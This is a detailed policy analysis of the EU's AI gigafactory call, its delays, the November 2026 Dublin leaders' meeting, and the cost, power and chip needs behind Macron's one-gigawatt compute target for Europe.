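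EuroHPC JU expressly allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers, the large early customers that make a site viable. The services they sell from their part of the site may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. Public money could therefore reduce the risk of building data centres that mainly serve the companies the EU wants to depend on less. Open Future also objects that the plan assumes Europe will need very large, central compute sites. Paying for such sites before the demand exists pushes European developers towards models that need them.

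The Commission's first argument for what the tender calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" is cost. Each site costs €4 billion to €5 billion or more, so the EU could not build seven gigafactories with the money it has, and it would have to keep paying for electricity and new chips afterwards. A public customer that commits early makes it easier for private investors to supply the rest. In this model, large foreign customers keep the machines busy in the first years while European demand grows. Bidders must present a plan with dates for widening their customer base in Europe.

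Both sides can cite Deutsche Telekom, whose chief executive, Tim Höttges, said it would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. His condition supports the Commission's view that companies will not build without a committed buyer. It also suggests that a large European telecoms company doubts that enough European customers will come on their own.

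The protections are stricter about who owns a gigafactory than about who uses it. In March 2026, KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC JU to exclude groups in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant or controlling position. The rule on European control of the coordinator partly meets this request. For customers, EuroHPC JU relies mostly on screening and on bidders' plans for diversification, which are hard to enforce if European customers do not appear. Reserving a minimum share of capacity for European firms would address the objection more directly, but it would make a site harder to finance because the operator might have to leave machines idle.

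Open Future's doubt about scale is harder to settle. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, so a good model does not always need a site with 100,000. A developer can also serve its customers from several smaller sites. Gigafactories are easiest to justify for training frontier models, but few European firms can currently afford to train them.

### Why the call was late

TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported that the Commission originally aimed to open the call by the end of 2025. EuroHPC JU's guidance later gave the date as February 2026 "or later". The date then slipped to May and again to July, nearly eighteen months after the Paris announcement. Maria Nowicka, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, said she had lost count of the delays.

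Part of the delay came from the law and ministers' changes to it. According to a Council of the European Union document, ministers adjusted the procurement rules to comply with the EU's Financial Regulation. Under the new approach, EuroHPC JU and the participating governments had to sign a joint purchasing agreement before the call could open. Governments that wanted a site also had to commit money before knowing whether a bidder in their country would win. EuroHPC JU accepted provisional commitments from countries that had not yet passed their 2026 budgets, but required firm ones before bidding closed.

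A funding shortage caused further delay. By June 2026 five sites were planned, but the EU could fund only two before its next budget began in 2028, The Next Web reported. At least two groups were reconsidering whether to bid if the project shrank. The original report, *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues* by Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga, described potential partners losing interest. In the July call, the EU dealt with the shortage by spreading the available €1 billion over seven smaller first phases.

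Private investors also had to supply 65% of the money, which was already causing delays in some countries, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. In April, *EU's AI 'gigafactories' project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026) listed limited access to advanced technology and dependence on Nvidia as further causes. The Commission later signed letters of intent with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the winners, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

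By June, about ten groups were still expected to bid. Comparing that with the 76 expressions of interest exaggerates the fall, because expressing interest took little effort and companies had since formed groups. Individual companies' decisions are better evidence of declining interest. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, was building its own data centre south of Berlin without waiting for a subsidy. Telefónica, which led a Spanish bid, was considering a stake of only 10% to 15%.

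Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the plan's national framing and called for something Europe-wide and "much larger". The July call allows a gigafactory to span several countries. But EuroHPC JU cannot award a contract unless the host country has firmly committed money for the first phase, so a strong bid can still fail because of one government's budget.

### The timetable in December 2026

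Bidding was due to close on 12 November 2026, the day before the Dublin meeting. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That report came three weeks before the original deadline, and bidders for large contracts often file at the last moment, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that nobody wanted to bid. On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for medium-scale sites until February, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their commitments.

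| Step | Timetable of July 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bids for large-scale sites | Close 12 November 2026 | Closed 3 December 2026 |
| Bids for medium-scale sites | Close 12 November 2026 | Close 4 February 2027 |
| Selection of winners | Early 2027 | Medium-scale sites cannot be chosen before February |
| Opening | Within 18 months of the contract | Same limit |
| Expansion | From 2028, if the EU budget provides the money | Same condition, with up to 12 months to build |

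EuroHPC JU keeps bids confidential while it evaluates them, so only the bidders that have announced themselves are known. One of them, AION, includes the telecoms companies Orange and Iliad, the electricity company EDF and the computer maker Bull, according to EDF. In Spain, Telefónica's group has proposed a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia that would start at 54 megawatts and could grow to 179, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

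Portugal plans to bid with a site at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time and the same amount from EuroHPC JU, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). These amounts match the first-phase terms for a large-scale site. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy. A bid can run to 300 pages. Bureaucracy was also holding back the Czech project, according to Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita*.

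Three days after the Dublin meeting, Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda announced a joint bid for a gigafactory across several Nordic and Baltic countries. They named sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia but had not yet chosen one in Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Their bid is closer to the European approach that Mensch wanted, although at least one site must eventually hold 75,000 H100 equivalents by itself.

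The Commission wanted the first gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). A large-scale site could still meet that date if the winner builds faster than the contract requires. If EuroHPC JU signs the contract in April 2027, the site must open by October 2028 with at least 40,000 H100 equivalents. A medium-scale site with a contract signed in July 2027 would have until January 2029 to open with 25,000.

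## The Dublin meeting of 13 November 2026 and what Macron wrote

### Why Costa called the meeting

EU leaders decided in the summer of 2026 to hold a meeting dedicated to AI, which they had previously dealt with as part of digital policy. The EU had passed its main AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year*, citing Politico, attributes the decision to a realisation that AI was now a matter of "national security and geopolitical influence" as well as regulation. Many Europeans wanted to depend less on American technology. The US secretary of state had told American diplomats to play down the idea that Washington has a "kill switch" that could cut off foreign users' access to AI.

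A coalition led by 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists added to the pressure on 15 October with an open letter to the leaders, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They wrote that Europe had a fraction of its rivals' capital and compute, and that "what is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035". The warning is too strong, since the EU found its first money for gigafactories partway through the current budget, but most of what it hopes to spend on them depends on the next one.

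In *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, Costa (2026) invited the leaders on 3 November to discuss AI. He wrote that because the technology was developing so quickly, "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (quoted by Stanciuc). The letter covered competitiveness, technological sovereignty, security and the consequences of AI's rapid development, according to Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ budú v Dubline rokovať o umelej inteligencii a jej vplyve* (2026). On X that evening, Costa also mentioned international cooperation on governing AI, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). He was therefore proposing a wider discussion than Macron, who wanted to discuss supplying European firms with compute and capital.

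Ireland had already hosted another AI event in Dublin on 14 October. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* describes it as a conference for political leaders, chief executives, investors and academics. The conference opened a month of European AI events. The November meeting was for the 27 national leaders and the heads of the EU institutions.

### Five kinds of dependence

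Before the meeting, the leaders received a steering note, a short paper that sets out the questions for discussion. It listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models as technologies that companies outside Europe supply, according to EconoTimes.

These dependencies build on one another. A hospital in Lyon can use a Mistral model through Microsoft's cloud. The model is European, but an American company runs the computers, Nvidia designed the chips, and much of the software in between is American. If the hospital moved the model to a French-owned data centre, it would no longer depend on a foreign cloud company, but it would still need Nvidia's chips.

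Software can tie a developer to one supplier even when another has machines available. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its accelerators. A rival chip with the same raw speed is worth less to them until someone has adapted their code to it and checked that it runs well. Cloud services have a similar effect because providers rent out storage, databases and security tools along with the computers. A customer that has built its systems around these tools must rebuild parts of those systems to leave.

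Macron's call for computing power directly addresses computing and, if European companies run the new data centres, cloud services. It could indirectly help with models, but would do little about chips or software.

The note linked stronger European capacity to public and private investment, new infrastructure and clean energy at affordable prices. Differences in energy prices have a small effect on the total cost. For a site drawing a full gigawatt all year, a difference of €10 per megawatt-hour changes the electricity bill by about €88 million a year, less than 1% of the €10 billion a year that Macron's estimate for a gigawatt implies. An early grid connection is probably worth more to a developer than cheaper electricity, because chips lose value while they wait for power.

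### The day in Dublin

The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, hosted the meeting at the Convention Centre Dublin, and Costa chaired it. About 50 leaders had met in the same building the day before for the European Political Community, a forum that also includes countries outside the EU.

Two outside speakers joined the leaders. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, took part in the session on competitiveness, according to EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026). He spoke about Europe's position in AI worldwide. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, joined the session on AI's effects on society. Xinhua reported before the talks that this session would cover safety, cybersecurity and employment. Leaders also considered children's rights, democratic processes and market concentration.

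Mensch could describe a shortage of compute from experience, but he also ran the company that Macron named two days later as a beneficiary of new capacity. No bank, hospital or manufacturer was among the guests to explain why it had chosen an American model over a European one, or what would make it switch. This was a significant gap because the discussion was partly about finding customers, although the leaders' own governments buy a great deal of software.

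The war in Ukraine took up part of the day. Costa's invitation of 3 November announced a discussion of AI, whereas the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) listed both AI and support for Ukraine. On 5 November Costa had confirmed a request from the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, to discuss who should represent Europe in the peace talks. Stanciuc attributes the addition of Ukraine to the later arrival of the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, who came to Dublin to meet President Volodymyr Zelenskyy after talks in Moscow. Their visit probably made an existing item more urgent rather than adding a new one.

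On the morning of the EU leaders' first meeting on AI, Euronews expected a dispute over a Ukraine envoy to dominate (*Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit*, 2026). Newpost's *Σύνοδος στο Δουβλίνο* (2026) reported that the leaders would also discuss the presidency of the European Central Bank.

### Macron's post

Macron posted on X the same day. *Roundup* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua at about 9 p.m. Dublin time, reported that he had called for greater investment, faster decisions, and access for European AI companies to computing power, capital and customers within Europe. Xinhua paraphrased the post, so the emphasis may not be exactly his.

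Xinhua's account gives no sum, deadline or method of delivery for any of the demands. Njeh reported that Macron supplied several of these on 15 November, when he looked back on the week.

| Demand on 13 November | Figure or date given on 15 November | Means mentioned on 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | One gigawatt before the end of 2028 | A common European strategy for data centres, with some capacity reserved for European users |
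| Greater investment | About €50 billion over five years | The EU budget, among other sources |
| Capital for firms | No amounts | An existing public-private fund for the largest investments, and a planned technological sovereignty fund |
| Customers in Europe | None | A meeting with industrial companies in Paris on 2 December |
| Faster decisions | "As quickly as possible" for raising the €50 billion | None |

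For compute, "within Europe" can refer to where the machines are or to who owns and uses them. Macron's call on 15 November for reserved capacity suggests use as well as location, but Njeh's report doesn't give the share to be reserved, which matters a great deal. Reserving a fifth of a gigawatt, for example, would set aside 200 megawatts, the amount Mistral already hoped to have across Europe by the end of 2027. That would double Mistral's planned capacity if Mistral got all of it, but would add little for each firm if a dozen shared it.

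A government would also need a way to enforce a reservation. It could require one in return for a fast grid connection or public money, or it could buy the computing time and pass it on, as in the gigafactory plan.

It is unclear from Xinhua's paraphrase who should invest more in infrastructure. Macron's later figure is higher per year than the total the Commission proposed for digital projects in the European Competitiveness Fund. National governments, private investors or both would therefore have to supply much of the money.

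A new AI firm may need a few million euros from an investor who accepts that most such firms fail, while an established one such as Mistral needs hundreds of millions or billions, which few European funds can provide. The existing fund that Macron mentioned is for the largest investments. It is probably the Scaleup Europe Fund, which helped lead Mistral's €3 billion round in September. It can help keep an established firm in European hands but does little for a start-up looking for its first investor. One reason to concentrate on later rounds is that European firms rely heavily on foreign investors for them.

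A promise of customers is harder to turn into policy than a promise of chips, because buyers have to choose a European product. Governments can do so in their own purchasing, and Macron had argued for European preference in Berlin a year earlier, but governments have much less influence over what a car maker or a bank buys. The Paris meeting was a way to ask such companies directly to buy European. Its guests were to include BMW, as well as ASML and Airbus, which were already Mistral's customers.

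The demand for faster decisions covers several kinds of delay without addressing any in particular. They range from the unanimous vote on the EU's long-term budget to the legal changes that delayed the gigafactory call. Permits and grid connections, which took up much of the time before work began at Fouju, are mostly national matters.

Macron said he would defend his strategy in the EU budget talks, but a project due by the end of 2028 would have to order its chips and secure its power before most of that money arrived. National governments could act sooner, as could private investors who were confident that the public money would follow.

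Mistral already had a data centre south of Paris, European shareholders and large European customers, so judged by location alone, it had some of everything Macron asked for. His complaint was therefore that there was too little of it, but the post as reported did not say how much was needed.

### What other leaders put first

Costa agreed with much of this. He called for more public and private investment and fewer critical dependencies, and said the Competitiveness Fund would be decisive. But he also wanted Europe to adopt AI faster, which can conflict with Macron's demand for European customers. A small manufacturer that starts using an American model may become more productive, but it gives no business to a European developer and adds to Europe's dependence on American providers.

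Forcing companies to buy European could lead some to put off buying if the European model is worse or costs more, and Europe would then lose part of the benefit Costa was hoping for. The two aims fit together best where a European product is already good enough, or where the customer, like many of Mistral's, highly values control over its data and model.

Costa emphasized trust more than Macron did in his post. "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed," he said after the meeting, according to EconoTimes. He stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said AI's effects on society would be a central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit.

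Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed to the seven planned gigafactories and the €30 billion they were expected to attract, Xinhua reported. She also estimated that Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion, and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting. Her position was close to Macron's on the need for investment, but she cited no data-centre plan other than the gigafactories, which were already behind schedule.

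Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten was Macron's closest partner among the national leaders. Macron announced in Dublin that the two would host the Paris meeting of European technology leaders, and they chaired it together on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). Their governments had called in September for large equity investments in promising European firms. Germany was also to take part in the Paris meeting, but its government had opposed Macron's proposal in February for joint EU borrowing, and the question of who should borrow to fund European AI firms remained unsettled.

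Meloni's priority for Dublin was representation in the Ukraine talks. Martin was in a different position from Macron on technology because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, where they employ many people and pay a great deal of tax. A strict European preference could hurt them. His government's October conference had focused on how Europe could apply AI, which was closer to Costa's call for adoption.

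### What they agreed and what they left open

The leaders discussed how to pay for AI development, reduce dependencies and spread the technology among businesses and public administrations. They ended the meeting by calling for greater investment and stronger cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua. This supported Macron's general direction but did not commit any government to a sum.

They were more specific about Ukraine. Costa announced that afternoon that a European negotiating team would include the EU institutions, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, although the European Council's summary of the meeting called the arrangement a proposal. There was no comparable list of who would do what on AI.

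EconoTimes noted that the published account did not specify how governments and private investors would divide the cost. Leaders can easily support more investment while each expects someone else to pay for it. If public bodies paid a third of Macron's €50 billion, the share envisaged for the gigafactories, they would need nearly €17 billion. If they paid a tenth, they would need €5 billion, but private investors would bear far more of the risk that the machines go unused.

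The call for investment also left the size of the Competitiveness Fund to the budget negotiators. It did not settle what share of new computing capacity European firms should get, or whether public buyers should have to favour them. Whether Macron's demands for compute and customers are met depends heavily on those choices.

The leaders were due to hold a formal European Council meeting on 26 and 27 November, with Ukraine's 2027 financing needs on the agenda. Costa said they would return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in eastern Belgium. Bidding for the medium-scale gigafactories closes the day before. If governments meet their deadline for the long-term budget, the leaders will know by the February meeting how much the EU can spend.

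## Macron's target of one gigawatt by the end of 2028, tested in numbers

Njeh reported that on 15 November 2026 Macron asked for one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028. It would cost about €50 billion over five years, and part of it would be reserved for European firms. Macron said it would keep Mistral in the competition. Qué!'s *Macron señala a Mistral IA como la baza europea* (2026) gives the deadline as "before 2028", a year earlier. The later date is more plausible because even the first phase at Fouju is not due until early 2028.

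Mistral's Arthur Mensch had given very similar numbers six months earlier. On 12 May, he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that one gigawatt takes an investment of $50 billion over five years (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said Mistral aimed to have a gigawatt of its own by 2029, which he called "still insufficient".

Macron's target for Europe is therefore about the same as Mistral's target for itself, with a slightly earlier deadline. Other European developers would gain little if he meant Mistral's gigawatt, but if he meant a gigawatt for several firms to share, Mistral would need to find the rest of its planned capacity elsewhere.

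### What a gigawatt would hold and cost

Cooling and electrical losses take perhaps 10% to 20% of the power at an efficient site, which leaves 800 to 900 megawatts of the gigawatt for servers. At 1.7 kilowatts per Blackwell accelerator, or about 2 if the site also runs storage and ordinary servers, that is enough for 400,000 to 530,000 accelerators.

Two other figures give similar results. At Mensch's rule of thumb of 2 kilowatts per accelerator, the whole gigawatt would power 500,000. NVIDIA gives a figure of 18,000 accelerators for Mistral's 44-megawatt data centre south of Paris, and a gigawatt at that density would power about 410,000. Chips sold in 2028 will probably draw more power each, so a real site might hold fewer of them and still do more computing.

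At €50 billion, the capacity costs €50 per watt, or about €110,000 over five years for each of 450,000 accelerators. The chip and its server account for less than half of that, judging by Mistral's bank loan of March 2026. Mistral borrowed €722 million to buy 13,800 GPUs, or about €52,000 per accelerator (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*).

Macron's total looks realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the capital cost of a large site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At the exchange rate of Mistral's loan, about $1.15 to the euro, 800 to 900 megawatts of server power would cost €31 billion to €34 billion. That leaves €16 billion to €19 billion for electricity, staff, repairs and interest.

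The money is harder to reconcile with the 2028 deadline. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to €10 billion a year, or only about €21 billion by the end of 2028. The builders have to pay for the site and the chips before the site opens, so they would be €10 billion to €13 billion short. They could borrow against the later payments, lease the chips, or open about two-thirds of a gigawatt on time and add the rest later.

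Mensch put France's average electricity surplus at nearly 9 gigawatts. Running the whole project at full load would take about a ninth of that, or 8.76 terawatt-hours a year.

### How it compares with American sites

Epoch AI ranks data centres by the power available to their computers. A site drawing one gigawatt from the grid would have 800 to 900 megawatts for its computers, so Macron's target should be compared using that figure. If Macron meant a gigawatt for the computers alone, the site would need 1.1 to 1.25 gigawatts from the grid.

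| Site | Power for computers, November 2026 | Planned power for computers | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Not among the five largest plans | |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Not among the three largest | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | Not among the three largest | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
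| Meta Hyperion | Not among the three largest | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Macron's gigawatt | Not built | 800–900 MW | End of 2028 |

If Macron's plan succeeds, Europe will have added roughly as much capacity by the end of 2028 as OpenAI had at Abilene two years earlier. The five largest planned American sites total 9.1 gigawatts, about ten times as much.

Some American companies plan on a far larger scale. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also builds AI data centres, had 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and aimed for about 13 gigawatts in 2027. They think the target is possible and have identified over 9 gigawatts of it, though 13 gigawatts would roughly equal everything Google has built since 1999.

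American companies also spend far more. Quartz (2026) reported that the four largest American cloud companies invested $413 billion in 2025 and expected to invest $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Macron's €10 billion a year is less than 2% of what they expected to invest in 2026.

Chinese sites are difficult to compare. None is among Epoch AI's five largest planned sites, but Chinese owners disclose little. American export controls also restrict China's access to the best Nvidia chips, and a gigawatt of less efficient Chinese accelerators does less computing. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that North America accounted for 80% of the power in the giant projects that developers proposed in 2025, leaving 20% for the rest of the world, including China and Europe.

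A gigawatt will also support more computing in 2028 than it does today. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power has doubled every ten, according to its *AI data centers*. The difference comes mostly from better chips. If both trends continue, a gigawatt of capacity that opens at the end of 2028 will do about twice as much computing as a gigawatt that opened in November 2026. Buyers who order their chips late therefore get more computing for their money but have less time to deal with a late delivery.

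### What it could train and whom it could serve

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2028. At the same ratio of chips to power, Macron's gigawatt would power the equivalent of about 2.5 million. That is four times the minimum for all seven planned EU gigafactories after their expansion, although those sites must have nearly as much power. The EU therefore requires very few chips for the electricity it asks bidders to secure.

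An H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so 2.5 million of them would sustain about 10²¹ operations a second. Developers do not publish how much computing their best models take, but outsiders estimate that training Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The leading models of late 2026 may have taken several times more.

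The whole gigawatt could train a model of Grok 4's size in about six days, and one that needs ten times as much computing in about two months. With a fifth of the gigawatt, the first model would take about a month and the second about nine and a half months. Developers also need a lot of computing for experiments before the final run, so the real times would be longer.

These figures also assume that the chips are on one site, as training usually requires. If a common European strategy split the gigawatt among small data centres in every willing country, the capacity would be much less useful for training.

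Macron's claim about Mistral is fair if staying in the competition means training models far larger than its present ones. Mensch said Mistral needs tens of megawatts for its present models, and a fifth of the gigawatt, or 200 megawatts, would be several times that. That much power would not put Mistral level with OpenAI, whose Stargate programme had about seven gigawatts planned by May 2026, according to Quartz.

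*Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (2026), a paper on the French proposal Plan Prométhée, estimates that entering the global AI race would cost France €620 billion over three years, most of it private capital. That is more than twelve times Macron's sum, over a shorter period, and roughly what the four American cloud companies expected to spend in 2026 alone.

The gigawatt would be more useful for running models. Mensch estimated that an employee who delegates a lot of work to AI needs about one kilowatt, or half an accelerator. One gigawatt could therefore serve about a million such employees, roughly 0.5% of the EU's workforce. People who ask only a few questions a day need much less, so the same machines could serve many millions of them.

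Mensch said a company that runs a gigawatt well can sell about $20 billion of AI services a year, twice its yearly cost. Mistral was aiming for annual revenue of €1 billion by the end of 2026. European developers would need about seventeen times that revenue to fill the gigawatt at the level of sales Mensch described, and about eight and a half times to cover its yearly cost.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested to Mensch that the AI industry could be in a bubble. He replied that in a bubble people overestimate demand, whereas AI companies were short of chips, memory and electricity. But he acknowledged that the economics did not yet fully work. A company that spends $50 billion on a gigawatt has to earn $100 billion from it, he said, and its customers have to get $200 billion of value. The shortage in 2026 is good evidence that an operator could have found customers for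 a gigawatt of capacity that year, but it is a weak guide to prices in 2031, when Macron's five years end.

### How to reserve capacity for European firms

Chatelain also asked Mensch whether regulation could prevent foreign companies from occupying most of the new data centres. Mensch said European law did not currently allow this, because access to electricity follows a principle of neutrality. If he is right, a grid operator cannot move a developer up the queue for being French, and governments would have to tie any reservation of capacity to public money or purchases.

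Suppose they reserve 200 megawatts, a fifth of the gigawatt, and European firms use only half of it for a year. At €10 million per megawatt, the idle 100 megawatts cost €1 billion. Electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost, according to Mensch, and idle chips use little of it, so the loss is about €0.9 billion. Who bears the loss depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | How European firms get the capacity | Who pays for the idle half | Approximate cost of a year |
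|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | They buy the chips and buy or rent the building | The owner | €0.9 billion |
| Long lease | They agree to pay for a fixed amount for several years | The tenant | €0.9 billion plus the landlord's margin |
| Quota | The operator must keep 200 MW for them | The operator, or other customers through prices about 10% higher | €0.9 billion |
| Priority access | Other customers use the chips until a European firm needs them | The operator, through a discount to customers it may interrupt | €0.3 billion if the discount is 30% |

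Owning its machines gives a developer the most control but requires the most capital. An owner can reduce its losses by renting out spare machines, and Mistral already does something similar. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use part of the computing infrastructure Mistral is building in Europe, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The contract gives Mistral income it can borrow against. However, an American company will use some of the French company's capacity, and a strict quota could have prevented the deal.

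The leading American developers do not always own their machines either. OpenAI will use chips that Oracle owns in New Mexico, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a site owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. A frontier developer can therefore rely on a long lease if it can commit to years of payments.

A quota costs the taxpayer nothing at first, which makes it attractive to governments. But the operator loses money whenever European demand is weak, and would probably ask for compensation or build elsewhere. Priority access wastes the least computing capacity because somebody is nearly always using the chips. It works if the other customers are training models, since they can save their progress and resume later, but a company that runs a hospital's AI system cannot accept interruptions.

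A long lease with the right to sublet is probably the best choice for a growing developer such as Mistral. The developer secures the capacity years ahead and can recover part of the cost if its own customers come later than expected. A public guarantee on some of the rent would make such a lease affordable for smaller firms, though taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

### American chips

About €22 billion of the €50 billion would pay for computing hardware, nearly all of it built around American chips. The US government decides who may buy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped imports of advanced AI chips by 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal but not France or Germany. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect. A similar rule in 2027 could stop part of a common European project while its data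 centres are still under construction.

European buyers could also be too small to get their chips on time. In September 2026, SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 accelerators by the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). Europe's whole gigawatt would be a smaller order, and when chips are scarce, Nvidia has good commercial reasons to serve its largest customers first.

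Mensch told the inquiry that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without suppliers from outside Europe. He sees sovereignty as having something to bargain with, which a continent that imports all its digital services lacks. He also said that if Europe supplies only the electricity, about 90% of the value goes elsewhere. European companies that also run the machines and sell the AI services keep a large part of that value, even if they use American chips.

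This is a good argument against renting from American cloud companies, which use mostly the same chips and can also cut off the service. It is less convincing as a case for independence, because Europe would have to replace the chips after perhaps five years, on whatever terms the US government then allowed. Europe would have a stronger bargaining position if it also made some of the chips, but Macron's gigawatt target would not lead to that by itself.

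### Grid connections and permits

Macron's deadline is about 25 months after his statement. Major American sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction starts, according to Epoch AI data reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI measures this using satellite images and permits. Macron's deadline falls within that range only for a site that is ready to build now, with its permits and grid connection settled.

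American developers save time by generating their own electricity. Morales reports that SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant for its accelerators. The developers of the largest campuses that Uptime Intelligence tracks plan to run them independently of the grid. Gas turbines are usually the quickest way to do this, but a French site that used them would lose its main advantage, low-carbon electricity.

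Grid connections are the main source of delay for European data centre developers. According to *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026), waits for a connection already last years in parts of Europe, and data centres could account for around 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030. Developers are moving to where they can connect. The average European site planned for 2026 to 2028 is 175 kilometres from a major city, compared with 46 kilometres for sites completed between 2022 and 2025.

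Kapoor also asks what local communities get in return for scarce grid capacity. The Schwarz Group's planned site near Rostock, in northern Germany, would start at 240 megawatts, about as much power as 600,000 households use, and employ around 120 people. At the same ratios, Macron's gigawatt would use as much power as 2.5 million households and create about 500 permanent jobs. Kapoor does not oppose such projects but wants developers to help pay for the grid and add renewable generation.

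Macron's long-term answer is nuclear power. On 2 December he promised eight more large reactors. *Pour alimenter les géants de l'IA, Emmanuel Macron promet 8 nouveaux réacteurs* (Guyot, 2026) links the promise to AI companies' demand for electricity. None of these reactors can supply power by 2028, as France's most recent one, Flamanville 3, took 17 years from the start of construction to grid connection.

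Building several smaller sites is a more practical way to reach one gigawatt than building a single large one. Mensch said that Mistral often builds clusters of about 40 megawatts and planned an 80-megawatt centre in France for 2027. He did not expect to reach a gigawatt before 2028 or 2029. Twelve 80-megawatt sites would provide 960 megawatts, and a delay at one would not delay the others.

The other possibility is to use the large sites on RTE's fast track, though some may not connect until 2029. Foreign investors back most of the large projects, so Macron's deadline may depend less on new permits than on whether European firms can afford to rent space from those investors. The firms would have to move quickly, because Mensch expected the companies with the most capital to take France's surplus electricity within two years.

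### Frontier models or wider use

Most of the economic benefit of AI will probably come from ordinary companies that use it, and they can do that with American or Chinese models. In November 2025 Macron said that all major companies and most small and medium-sized ones should be using AI "in concrete ways" by 2030, Yeni Şafak (2025) reported. France planned to send out 300 AI ambassadors to help businesses, but a report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, found resistance to AI in 32% of small and very small firms.

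Divided among the EU's roughly 26 million small and medium-sized businesses, €10 billion a year comes to less than €400 each. A critic could reasonably argue that governments would do more good by spending the money on helping such firms, but a programme would have to choose its firms carefully to achieve much.

Evidence of the benefits is also incomplete. Mensch said Mistral spent the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI and had doubled its productivity in six months. But Mistral is a software company that makes AI itself, and he acknowledged that heavy industry would find it harder. When Chatelain asked for studies of the whole economy, Mensch said there were not yet many.

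Wider use needs computing power too, which is the best reply to the critic. If a tenth of the EU's workers used AI as heavily as Mensch expects, they would need about 20 gigawatts. So if adoption goes well, Europe will use far more than Macron's gigawatt, and the question is how much of it European companies will supply. Mensch expects European employers to spend about €1 trillion a year on AI within three or four years, mostly on imports unless Europe builds its own capacity. He extrapolates from his own company, which would benefit, so the figure is probably much too high for that date, but even a tenth of it would be a large import bill.

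European companies could also run open-weight Chinese models on European machines and save the cost of training. Mensch counters that developers have to train large models themselves to know what is in them and control them. He uses large models to produce smaller, cheaper ones, a technique called distillation, but said this cuts costs and does not make up for lost time. Control matters most to customers such as armies, while a company that wants to summarise its invoices may be satisfied with any good model.

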